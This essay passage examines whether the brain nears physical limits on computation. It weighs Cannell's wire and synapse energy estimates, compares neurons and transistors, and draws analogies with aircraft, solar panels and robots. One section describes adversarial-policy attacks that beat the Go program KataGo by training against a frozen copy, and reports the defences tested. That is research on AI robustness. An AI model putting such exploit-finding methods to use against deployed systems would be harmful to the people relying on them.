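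His argument about wires goes as follows:

1. A bit must have enough energy to stand out from random heat. Cannell allows 0.1 electronvolts for an unreliable bit and 1 electronvolt, about 55 times the Landauer limit, for a reliable one.
2. A wire is a row of tiles about one nanometre long, which is roughly the wavelength of an electron at that energy.
3. Each tile has to copy the bit from the tile before it and loses the bit's energy in doing so. Sending a reliable bit therefore costs about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre.
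4. The brain has about 10⁹ metres, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, of axons and dendrites. If they carry 10 bits a second on average, the minimum power is 10¹⁸ × 10 × 10⁻¹⁹, or 1 watt.

The model also gives an energy loss of 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit per millimetre, close to the loss in the wires of real chips. Cannell took this as strong evidence for the model.

He made a similar estimate for synapses. When a pulse arrives, a synapse in effect multiplies the signal by the strength of the connection, using a flow of charged particles. The flow is noisy, so doubling the precision takes four times as many particles, and 8 bits of precision takes about 2¹⁶, or 65,000. At 0.1 electronvolts each, they use about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per multiplication, or between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. Adding the wires brings the minimum to between 1.1 and 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts that Cannell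 allows the brain for this work.

On this account, brains are slow because running faster takes more energy. Running the same circuits a thousand times faster would take about 10 kilowatts, and a million times faster would take 10 megawatts, in a space the size of a skull. Cannell argues that the same power can support either a very large, slow memory or a small, fast one, and that a creature that has to remember a lifetime of experience does better with the large one.

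### The replies

Moving a bit from one place to another requires no minimum amount of energy, because it doesn't erase the bit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) gives the example of a full hard drive drifting through space, which can carry its data any distance without using energy. Sending the bit reliably doesn't raise the minimum, because although a bit may need a lot of energy to stand out from the noise, a machine could in principle recover nearly all of that energy afterwards.

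A computer also doesn't have to multiply the way a synapse does. Cannell estimates that an 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts. DaemonicSigil calculates that a digital circuit could do it using less than 0.32 electronvolts, because the circuit takes in only 16 bits and so has at most 16 to erase.

Cannell answered that he had never meant to rule out reversible computers, and that hardly anyone is working on them. He agreed that he should have said "conventional computation" more consistently. This is a large concession because it means his argument rests on a judgement about which devices are practical, not on thermodynamics alone, and a new invention could overturn that judgement.

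Later in 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been sympathetic to Cannell's view and had given a talk on it, offered a prize for checking it (*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, 2023). The prize was for whoever moved the debate forward, and awarding it would not mean ruling on who was right. More than a hundred comments followed, and most of the important ones were about the wires.

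A commenter called spxtr objected that the one-nanometre tile has no physical meaning, because the electric field moves along the whole wire and signals do not hop from electron to electron. The commenter also calculated the heat loss of a commercial coaxial cable and found that it was below Cannell's limit. Cannell replied that thicker wires need longer tiles, and that with the right tile length his model matches real cables. But if engineers can reduce the loss by choosing a wire with longer tiles, the original figure is not a limit on wires in general.

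In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes (2023) explains why chips lose so much energy in their wires. Changing a wire's voltage means adding or removing charge, which uses energy in proportion to the square of the voltage. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but Byrnes calculates that about 0.7 millivolts would be enough for the wire alone. Chips use the higher voltage for both because that is much simpler. That voltage is about 700 times what the wires need, so they lose roughly 500,000 times as much energy as necessary.

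This also explains the close match that impressed Cannell. At 500 millivolts, the standard formula gives a loss of about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is within a factor of ten of his figure, though the formula doesn't involve tiles or the Landauer limit. Byrnes thinks the agreement is a coincidence. He doubts that engineers will eliminate the waste soon, because that would take something like a microscopic voltage converter at every transistor or a new kind of switch. Researchers have built some of these devices in laboratories, but making billions of them cheaply on one chip would be harder.

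Cannell then narrowed his claim. He wrote that wires can lose less energy if they are larger or slower, and that brains and chips have reached about the same compromise between size and energy even though evolution and engineers work very differently. He thinks this points to a real physical trade-off. It may, but that would not settle what a designer with more space could do.

The prize went to Byrnes, spxtr, DaemonicSigil (for a separate post on the time and energy needed to erase a bit) and Ege Erdil, who had first suggested testing the model on a cable. Each received $150, some of it from Cannell. Gietelink Oldenziel, who called himself a layman, concluded that the tile model was probably invalid, but he found much of what Cannell said about design trade-offs sensible.

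The wire model seems to have failed, but the brain could still be close to the energy-efficiency limit for ordinary chips. Ho and colleagues put that limit at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it does 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, and the best possible chips would be nearly 100 times as efficient. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's preferred range, the brain would be about as efficient as those chips. Cannell's conclusion about ordinary chips could be roughly right, but nobody knows the brain's computing power well enough to tell.

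### If the brain is close to the limit

If Cannell is right, once AI hardware matched the brain's efficiency, better conventional chips could give perhaps ten times as much computing per watt at most. To go further, developers would have to buy more power, use a different kind of hardware or write better software. This is a reason to expect slower progress after that point than Yudkowsky did.

A limit on energy efficiency would not hold AI at the human level, because a computer can use more than 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Even with hardware only 2 per cent as efficient as the brain, it could run the equivalent of a million brains. Cannell himself estimated that if people knew how the brain learns, about 1,000 graphics processors could run 1,000 brain-sized systems at around a kilowatt each. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, each system would use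 less than $900 of electricity a year, far less than a worker's salary.

Some writers have argued that a machine matching or exceeding the human brain would need too much energy to be feasible. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated that a computer with the power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, close to what all of humanity uses. Sandberg replied that this implies at least 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, which is more than most estimates for the brain. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a computer as efficient as an Nvidia H100 would need about 700 watts. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) makes a related case against superintelligence on present-day chips, although it accepts that it is possible in principle. Both arguments depend on how much computing the task takes, which can't be determined from the brain's power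 use.

AI already uses energy on a scale that no animal could. A human brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours by the age of 32. The largest training runs of 2026, at about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would use about 20,000 times as much on H100s running at full efficiency. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, think engineers can learn from the brain's efficiency. That efficiency would certainly make AI cheaper, but developers have so far paid for the extra electricity instead.

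Efficiency also depends on the method. In Sandberg's example, a person takes about an hour to sort a list of 1,000 items, and a computer takes microseconds. A 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour, while a 100-watt processor would use a tenth of a joule even if it took a millisecond. Even with synapses as good as physics allows, the person would still be less efficient, because people have to sort by a slow and roundabout method. Something similar may be true of harder tasks. Neurons are so slow that a brain can take only about a hundred steps in a second, so evolution could never have used a method that needs thousands of steps in a row, however little work it took overall.

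One of Cannell's critics thought he was arguing that AI can't become extremely superhuman because people are already near the cap. In the comments on DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell replied that he certainly didn't believe that. He expects smooth but enormous progress, leading to a world transformed by AI in the 2040s.

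## How neurons and transistors differ, and what each does well

Brains and chips differ in more than energy use. Their parts also differ in speed, reliability and wiring, sometimes by a factor of a million, so the two probably have different strengths and weaknesses.

### Part by part

A neuron does far more than a transistor. It combines signals from thousands of synapses, and it would take a great many transistors to do the same. An Nvidia H100 therefore isn't equivalent to a human brain, even though the chip has 80 billion transistors and the brain has 86 billion neurons. The closest match to one arithmetic step on a chip is probably the arrival of one pulse at a synapse, which in effect multiplies a signal by a stored strength.

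| Property | Brain | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| Switching speed | At most about 1,000 pulses a second | About 2 billion cycles a second |
| Signal speed | 1 to 100 metres a second | Roughly half the speed of light between chips, slower in the thinnest wires |
| Precision | About 26 distinguishable strengths per synapse, or just under 5 bits | The designer's choice, usually 4 to 64 bits |
| Noise | Many synapses fail to respond to most pulses | Errors so rare that most programs ignore them |
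| Energy per operation | About 0.2 picojoules per arriving pulse | About 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit FLOP |
| Connections | Thousands per neuron | A handful per logic gate |
| Memory | In the synapses that do the computing | Mostly apart from the arithmetic |
| Repair | Cells replace their own molecules | None, though chips include spare parts and error correction |
| Packing | Solid, with wiring in every direction | Mostly one layer of transistors under a dozen or so layers of wire |

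The precision figure comes from rats. Tom Bartol and colleagues estimated it in 2015 from how much synapses varied in size in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory.

The brain and chips are closer in energy efficiency than the brain's reputation suggests. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by the 10¹⁴ pulses that arrive each second gives 0.2 picojoules per pulse, including everything else the brain uses energy for. The brain is only three or four times as efficient as an H100 if each pulse is equivalent to one FLOP, but about 350 times as efficient if each is equivalent to 100, the top of Carlsmith's range.

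Fast, reliable parts are good for long chains of steps. If each step in a calculation were right 99.9 per cent of the time, a chain of 1,000 steps would be right only about 37 per cent of the time. Transistors fail so rarely that a chip can usually do billions of steps without an error. Neurons are noisier, and the brain partly makes up for this by having many of them carry roughly the same signal. If their errors are independent, averaging the signals of 100 neurons cuts the noise tenfold. Averaging works well for judging how far away a cup is, but badly for multiplying two nine-digit numbers.

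Slow parts have an advantage too, because they give off little heat and can sit close together. An H100 gives off up to 700 watts from a piece of silicon about three centimetres across, and engineers would struggle to get the heat out of a stack of many such layers. They do stack memory chips, which run cooler, but moving data from memory to the arithmetic units still takes much of the energy.

Neurons also maintain themselves. They replace most of their proteins within weeks or months, and many last as long as the person does. After a small stroke, other parts of the brain can sometimes take over some of the lost function. A broken transistor can't repair itself, but a program can move to another chip.

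### What digital systems gain

The first digital advantage Genewein and colleagues describe is that people have an AI's complete code. Any digital computer with enough power can run it, so an AI can move to a faster or more economical machine, perhaps while it is working. Its parts can also run on different kinds of hardware in different places. Operators can stop it for a year and resume it exactly where it left off.

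An exact copy of an AI system includes what the system has learned as well as its program. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and training a second one takes just as long. A developer that has trained one specialist AI can run a thousand more by paying only for the computers, and can shut them down when demand falls.

A language model can take in several books within seconds, while a person reading 250 words a minute needs more than five hours for an 80,000-word book. People can keep only about four unrelated items in mind at once, whereas some language models have had a working memory of more than 700,000 words since 2024. More computing power can also speed up a single line of reasoning or let a system follow many at once. Genewein and colleagues consider this a major advantage even if returns diminish.

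Copies can also share what they learn. One copy's experiences can help to train another, and identical copies can average the changes that learning makes to their adjustable values. Genewein and colleagues point out that this sharing has a limit, because a record of someone else's decisions may not contain enough information to learn how to make them. For example, a program trained on recordings of a good driver who brakes whenever the dashboard brake light is on might learn to wait for the light before braking.

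Of these advantages, shared learning seems most likely to improve the quality of thought, because new ideas often come from combining knowledge that no single person has.

### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, described how engineers could save energy by giving up the ability to copy a model exactly. A digital model's values work the same way on every suitable chip, but only because engineers run the transistors at high enough power to give identical results every time. Analog hardware could multiply with much less energy. The current through a component equals the voltage across it times its conductance, so the component multiplies just by letting current flow, and currents that meet in a wire add up without further work.

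Manufacturers wouldn't have to make such hardware very precisely, because each device could learn to use its own quirks. But what it learned would work only on that device and would be lost when the device broke. Hinton called this "mortal" computation.

Brains are mortal in this sense because the strengths of one person's synapses would be useless in another person's brain, where the neurons are connected differently. People therefore pass on knowledge by talking, writing and demonstrating, and the learner has to rebuild it. Hinton compared this to distillation, a method in which one neural network learns to imitate another's outputs.

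Distillation is slow. A model with a trillion 16-bit values contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which a 100-gigabit network link can copy in under three minutes. Sending the same bits at 10 bits a second, the rate Zheng and Meister found for most human behaviour, would take about 50,000 years. Many of the bits are redundant, so a teacher wouldn't need to convey them all, but even a millionth of them would take 18 days of nonstop talking. This comparison helped persuade Hinton in 2023 that digital intelligence might be better than the biological kind.

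These advantages come from being digital, not from being made of silicon, since what an analog silicon chip has learned could be lost with the chip, as a brain's knowledge is lost when it dies. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a paper on neural computing in molecules, light, living cells and other materials, predicts that such systems will complement digital computers. Many of them will still need digital parts for training, calibration and error control.

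### What brains do better

The brain uses little power, but AI can use less energy on some tasks. Google reported in August 2025 that its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours to answer a typical text question, the amount a brain uses in 43 seconds. The app therefore used less energy on any question that would take a person longer than that to answer equally well. This comparison leaves out the energy used in training, and a system that works for hours on many chips can easily use more energy than a person would.

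The brain's advantage in learning from little data is clearer. By the age of 13 a child has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), roughly 100,000 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the child also learns by seeing, handling objects and talking with parents. *Less is More* (Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues, 2025) argues that infants quickly learn how things in a scene relate to one another, with help from a framework that may be present from birth. It also argues that people often need only one or two examples to adapt to a new situation.

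People also keep learning throughout life, because the brain's synapses change as it works. Most language models keep the same weights after training and rely on notes or the text of earlier exchanges to retain new information.

The brain's limits may be useful. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, compares how much a system can compute with how fast it can communicate. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and people act on 10 bits a second, it does 10¹⁴ operations per bit. An H100 computes at about the same rate, but with a 400-gigabit network link it does only about 2,500 operations per bit. Lawrence argues that because people can exchange so little information, they have to build rich internal models of the world and of one another, which let them predict, plan and make themselves understood with only a few words. A machine that can send all its data may never need such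 models, so it may not learn them or may form very different ones.

Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that neurons' limited capacity favours short codes that keep the structure of what they represent and drop the rest. But a narrow channel can't be the whole explanation, because a cow communicates even less than a person does. Language models also have to compress what they learn. The version of Llama 3 with 70 billion adjustable values was trained on about 200 tokens of text for each value, far too much to store word for word. Genewein and colleagues accept that such models can reason with human abstractions to some degree, but aren't sure this solves the problem Lawrence describes.

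### Jagged profiles

Because brains and machines have different strengths, a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines. In 1988, Hans Moravec observed that computers could play draughts as well as an adult but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, which became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that this was because perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was recent. People don't notice how hard it is to pick up a cup because the brain does it without conscious effort.

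A second, more recent explanation is the shortage of training data. People have written down much of what they think but recorded very little of what their hands feel, and a robot can practise with real objects only in real time. Simulation can get around this when it is accurate enough. In 2023 a drone called Swift, trained largely in simulation, won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. Drone racing is much easier to simulate than work in a kitchen because it involves one well-understood machine on a known course.

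Researchers call an AI's capability profile jagged when its strengths and weaknesses are very uneven by human standards. Go provides an example. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang and colleagues, describes a program trained to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacking program played a frozen copy of KataGo repeatedly until it found a weakness.

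The attacker forms a group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's stones. KataGo has many chances to save them but keeps estimating a high chance of winning, even long after its position is lost. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the attack won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and an amateur can copy it. One of the researchers learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

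Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on the attack.** KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training games, and the new network never lost to the original attacker. But a retrained attacker won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network when it examined 4,096 positions a move. *Beyond the Board* reports that this fell to 27 per cent when KataGo examined 65,536. After the developer added more positions, yet another attacker beat the May 2024 network in 56 per cent of games, even at 65,536 positions a move.
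- **Repeated attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defending program could beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of games when the defender examined 512 positions a move.
- **A different kind of network.** The researchers built a professional-level Go program from a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. It lost to the same trick.

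Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself, so every opponent it meets shares its blind spot. According to KataGo's training site, the project began switching its self-play to transformers in August 2026. Nobody seems to have published a test of the attack on those networks, but the earlier experiment gives little reason to think that a change of design alone will fix the weakness.

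The attack shows that "superhuman" can describe a program's average performance but not its worst, though it doesn't show that KataGo is weaker than people at ordinary Go. Exact copying probably makes such weaknesses easier to find, because an attacker can practise against an unchanging copy of the program for as long as necessary. People may have similar weaknesses that no one has found, because nobody can practise this way against a human champion.

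Other gaps have closed quickly. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of puzzle games that come without rules or a stated goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent. Those scores don't mean that models solved fewer than 1 per cent of the levels. On each level a model is compared with the second-best of ten people who are new to the game, and its score is

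(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A model that solves a level in ten times as many actions therefore scores only 1 per cent.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at the benchmark's simple games, even though it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. The official test discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material, its score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The low score was therefore partly due to a lack of memory between moves rather than poor reasoning.

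By September the gap had almost closed under the more favourable conditions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent when it could keep its reasoning and 62.7 per cent with only the notes it chose to keep. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It also turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning, which is some evidence against Lawrence's worry that machines won't form abstractions of this kind.

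The standard test, which limits models to their own notes, remains harder for them. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score on this test, 81.2 per cent, and that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3 per cent on it but 100 per cent when its reasoning is kept. The organisers plan a new test for early 2027 that will require models to come up with new ideas.

Models improved from below 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in about six months while still running on transistors. The gains came from better training and better use of memory, so transistors can't have caused the original weakness.

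### Whether different parts can run the same algorithms

In principle, many kinds of hardware can carry out the same algorithm. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022) notes that people have built computers from gears, flowing liquid, marbles and Tinkertoys. A marble computer would be much slower than a chip at long division, but it would get the same answer.

Steven Byrnes, the physicist who questioned Cannell's account of wires, argues that to invent quantum mechanics, a person has to build models of the world, search through them, combine them and revise them. Neither pulses in a neuron nor currents in a transistor are naturally suited to those operations. Brains manage them through awkward workarounds, many of which deal with problems that only neurons have, so someone designing a machine to do the same thinking doesn't have to copy them.

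Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it adds two numbers would take a computer an enormous number of steps, but the computer can add the numbers directly in one. Similarly, an estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain may be a poor guide to the computation needed for thinking.

The weak point in this argument is how much computing chips might need. If the best algorithms for thought suited neurons but took a trillion times more computing on chips, it would hardly matter that chips could run them in principle. Byrnes thinks such a large gap is unlikely because a single graphics processor can already do so much with a language model. His view is an intuition rather than a proof, since the computing needed for different scientific problems varies by many orders of magnitude.

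Others think it is a mistake to treat an algorithm as separate from the material that runs it. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) cites Paul Thagard, who argues that real information processing depends on energy and therefore on materials. It also describes Milinkovic and Aru's "biological computationalism", the view that a living system's algorithm is inseparable from its material. Molecular processes directly affect the behaviour of the whole system, and in their view a digital computer can't reproduce this because it keeps software separate from hardware.

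Claims about how brains work may be right, but they would establish a limit on AI capability only if no other process could produce equally good results. Although a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, a simulated calculator still gives correct sums, and most intellectual work is more like calculation.

In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) also denies that intelligence is strictly independent of its substrate, the material that carries out the computation. He defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work a system does per unit of information it irreversibly processes. He simulated two ways of identifying which of several frequencies a signal has. The first used a bank of oscillators, and the one whose natural frequency matched the signal synchronised with it. The second used a digital counter to time each gap between the signal's zero crossings, then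 erased the count.

Both methods identified every frequency correctly, but the oscillators were about 1,000 times as efficient. Fagan's definition therefore makes them about 1,000 times as intelligent. It also means that a machine could solve a problem no person could and still count as less intelligent because it erased too much information. If capability means what a system can do, the two methods were equally capable, and the experiment supports Byrnes's view that the substrate mainly affects cost.

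The comparison also favours the oscillators because the digital design it uses erases its count at every crossing, which a reversible design would not have to do. The minimum energy needed to erase a 16-bit counter at room temperature is also tiny, at 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

A one-gigawatt data centre could run the equivalent of 50,000 brains even on hardware 1,000 times less energy-efficient than a brain, though its electricity costs would be much higher than if the hardware matched the brain's efficiency.

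## What wings, wheels and solar cells suggest

People have often built machines from different materials to do jobs that living things already did. Aircraft fly, as birds do, and solar panels collect sunlight, as leaves do. The limits of these machines came from their own materials, and the machines far outperform living things on some measures and do worse on others. If AI is like them, there is no reason to expect its limits to match the brain's.

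The strength of this argument depends on how closely AI resembles the older cases and on how those cases turned out. Their results were more mixed than people tend to remember.

### Birds and aircraft

A Boeing 747 cruises at about 900 kilometres an hour and can weigh nearly 400 tonnes at take-off. The heaviest flying birds weigh around 20 kilograms. Muscle power limits their weight. A bird twice as large in every dimension would weigh eight times as much and need about 11 times the power to stay in the air. Its muscles would supply less than eight times the power, because its wings would beat more slowly.

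Animals and machines are more closely matched in energy use. AI Impacts (2020) compared several flyers, and the figures below come from its middle estimates, counting each flyer's own weight as part of the load.

| Flyer | Energy to move 1 kg by 1 km | Distance on 1 kilojoule |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 0.45 kJ | 240 m |
| Boeing 747-400 | 1.6 kJ | 2 mm |
| Gossamer Albatross, a pedal-powered aircraft | 3.1 kJ | 3.3 m |
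| Monarch butterfly | 4.8 kJ | 350 km |
| Wright Flyer | 24 kJ | 13 cm |

The albatross needs less than a third as much energy per kilogram as the 747 to fly the same distance, while the butterfly needs about three times as much as the 747. If weight is ignored, the butterfly flies more than a hundred million times as far as the jet on the same amount of energy, mainly because it weighs about half a gram.

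In December 2020 Katja Grace summarized the results in *flights of wonder* as "Evolution mostly won." AI Impacts later added the Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone that scored about 50 times as well as the albatross, and now judges that engineers won on energy per kilogram. That judgment seems too generous, because the drone's score evidently leaves out most of the sunlight it collects on the way. An aircraft in level flight has to overcome drag equal to its weight divided by its glide ratio, the distance it glides forward for each metre it drops. Even with a perfect motor, the Zephyr would need a glide ratio of about 1,100 to reach its score, and the best sailplanes reach about 70. The albatross also gets some of its energy from outside, in its case from the wind.

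The same formula implies that a 747, with a glide ratio of about 17, turns only about a third of its fuel's energy into forward motion. Most of the rest leaves the engines as heat. An albatross's muscles also lose energy as heat.

### Leaves and solar panels

Plants store energy and solar panels don't, so comparing them directly would be unfair. *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship et al., 2011) therefore assumes that the panels' electricity is used to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, which stores about as much energy per reaction as photosynthesis does. A typical panel at the time turned at most 18 per cent of sunlight into electricity. After losses from the changing angle of the sun, water splitting and a mismatch in voltage, about 10 to 11 per cent of the year's sunlight would be stored in the hydrogen,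 whereas crops usually store no more than 1 per cent.

Plants convert sunlight more efficiently in the weeks when they grow fastest, reaching 3.5 per cent for plants such as wheat and 4.3 per cent for plants such as maize, against theoretical limits of 4.6 and 6 per cent. Plant pigments absorb only visible light, which carries about half the sun's energy, while silicon also absorbs some infrared. Plants also have two light-collecting systems in series that compete for the same colours, which wastes nearly half of the energy a better-matched pair could use. Blankenship and colleagues think that plants may have inherited some of this chemistry from ancestors that didn't use light at all.

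Yet one step of photosynthesis is close to perfect. In good conditions, nearly every particle of light that a plant absorbs sets off the reaction it should. That step's efficiency doesn't mean engineers have nothing left to gain. Likewise, a very efficient part of the brain wouldn't show that the whole brain was near a limit.

A solar cell made from one material can turn at most about 32 per cent of ordinary sunlight into electricity, because it can't use light below a certain energy and loses any energy above that threshold as heat. Engineers have passed that limit by stacking materials with different thresholds. In 2025 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi reached 34.85 per cent by putting a layer of perovskite, a crystal that makes better use of blue light, on top of silicon. The limit for more elaborate designs is about 66 per cent.

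Plants remain far ahead of solar panels in other ways. They turn air and water into thousands of complex substances, and they reproduce, which no solar panel can do.

### Wheels and legs

Sometimes engineers use a design that evolution couldn't reach. No animal has wheels, and a 1993 column in Science Musings gives the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's explanation. A wheel has to keep turning, so blood vessels and nerves can't cross into it from the body without twisting. Some bacteria have a tail that spins freely, which they supply by diffusion, as molecules drift across the gap. But a part ten times as wide has 100 times the surface and 1,000 times the volume to supply, so diffusion doesn't work for anything much larger than a bacterium. Engineers can build large wheels because steel doesn't need nutrients.

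An animal could perhaps grow a wheel from dead material, such as horn. Richard Dawkins gives another reason why none has. Evolution works through small changes that each have to be useful, or at least harmless, and half a wheel is useless. Engineers, however, can work for years on a prototype that isn't yet useful.

But wheels are better than legs only on some terrain. They have trouble with steps higher than about 40 per cent of their height, and on sand they can meet 10 to 15 times as much resistance as on concrete. When Roman roads in North Africa and the Middle East fell into disrepair, people gave up carts and went back to camels. The wheel owes much of its success to the roads people built for it. AI may benefit similarly from tasks that people have already put into digital form.

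### Motors, muscles and eyes

*Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) compares the parts that animals and robots use for running. The figures in the table come from the paper's supplementary materials (Burden, 2024).

| Measure | Animal | Machine | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per kilogram | 50 to 350 W (muscle) | 1,000 to 10,000 W (electric motor) | Muscle depends on repeated chemical reactions, and a motor can spin until it overheats |
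| Energy stored per kilogram | 6.7 kWh (fat) | 0.2 kWh (battery) | Fat burns with oxygen from the air, and a battery carries all its ingredients |
| Stiffness for its weight | 1 (bone) | About 7 (carbon fibre) | Bone is partly soft protein |
| Faintest detectable light | 1 photon (eye) | 1 photon (electronic detector) | None, since light comes in whole photons |
| Touch and strain sensors | Thousands | Usually under 100 | Animals grow sensors along with the nerves that serve them |

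The motor's advantage shrinks inside a real robot. Motors spin much faster than joints turn, so robots need gears, which add weight. Once Burden included the gears and springs, three robot joints in the supplement delivered between 94 and 426 watts per kilogram, about the same as muscle.

Evolution had already brought eyes to a limit that physics imposes on any detector, so engineers could only match them on that measure. But a telescope with a ten-metre mirror collects about two million times as much light as a fully open pupil.

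Burden and colleagues found that engineered parts matched or beat biological ones, with a few exceptions. Yet robots in 2024 still ran worse than animals, especially on rough ground. The researchers imagined a cyborg made from the best parts of both kinds, and doubted that anyone would know how to make it run as well as an animal. They concluded that engineers had good parts but couldn't yet combine them into a good runner. Similarly, fast transistors may not be enough to produce capable AI.

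Robots have improved a lot since then. In April 2026 a humanoid robot finished a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record, according to Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026). The previous year's winning robot took 2 hours 40 minutes. The 2026 robot pumped cooling liquid around its joint motors, as one would expect if heat is the main limit on motors. In August another robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?*. Even battery range has improved. A robot dog has completed a marathon on a single charge in 4 hours 19 minutes 52 seconds, according to Krywko's *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*.

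These were prepared courses, and people are slow runners by animal standards. A cheetah has run 100 metres in under six seconds.

### Crude aircraft and intricate birds

The Wright Flyer flew despite using about 50 times as much energy per kilogram as an albatross, by AI Impacts' estimates. It flew without being able to flap or soar, and before anyone fully understood how birds did either. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Kokotajlo, 2021) bases an argument about AI on this example.

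Kokotajlo argues that the brain would do things engineers can't reproduce, such as learning from little data, even if AI were easy to build. He was answering people who conclude from such abilities that transformative AI is a long way off. Suppose a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain would do everything a brain does. An animal's brain still couldn't be that large, because it would need too much food and wouldn't fit through the birth canal. Natural selection would therefore have favoured a small brain full of intricate shortcuts that are hard to understand. If we should expect an intricate brain whether AI is easy or hard, its intricacy is almost no evidence about which is true.

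A sceptic can repair the argument by showing that AI needs the feature and that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power. Kokotajlo sketches such an argument about learning from little data. An AI can't learn to run a company by failing at thousands of them, and decades of research had not produced machines that learn as efficiently as people. He thinks this is a good argument but wasn't persuaded, because someone in 1895 could have said much the same about birds' energy efficiency, which turned out to be unnecessary, or their control in the air, which turned out to be easier than it looked.

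He also claims that flight became possible once engines gave as much power for their weight as bird muscle. He guessed this before looking at data, and figures his research assistant collected fitted the guess. The Wright brothers' engine produced about 9 kilowatts and weighed about 80 kilograms, or roughly 110 watts per kilogram, which is well inside Burden's range for muscle. On this view, somebody flew in that decade because engines had improved, and the brothers' ingenuity made them the first to do it.

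For AI, the matching milestone would be enough computing power to train a brain-sized network for a human lifetime. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence that transformative AI will arrive at about that point, and asks for a study of more cases. The claim has gained little support since, because the largest training runs have probably used that much computing without producing transformative AI. Kokotajlo could answer that the networks are still smaller than a brain, if each adjustable value in a network counts as one synapse.

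His criticism of the sceptics holds whether or not that forecast was right. It also applies to arguments about a ceiling on AI capability. If AI lacks a feature that brains have, it is limited only at tasks that can't be done well without that feature.

### How far AI resembles an aircraft

Aircraft designers had a theory that applied to any wing. The Wright brothers studied birds, developed simple models of lift and tested them in wind tunnels, as *brains planes blimps and algorithms* recounts. They also had clear measures of success, such as speed and distance. Researchers have no theory of intelligence that covers both brains and machines, only "a muddle of details", in the words of Genetic Literacy Project's *The human brain may not be such a great model* (2020). Without one, nobody can calculate the limit for a neural network before it is built, as engineers can for a solar cell.

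A machine can exceed people at most of the work they care about without having every human ability, just as a jet can meet an airline's needs without doing everything a bird can. Some sceptics object, with some reason, that engineers never matched birds at flight in general. A jet is faster than an eagle but can't pluck a fish from a lake, land on a branch or feed itself. If versatility is what matters about intelligence, perhaps we should compare building AI with building a whole bird, which nobody can do.

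The usual examples may also have been chosen for their success, since people remember the aeroplane and forget the machines that still lag behind biology. Animals grow from a single cell, heal broken bones and reproduce, but no machine can make a complete copy of itself from raw materials.

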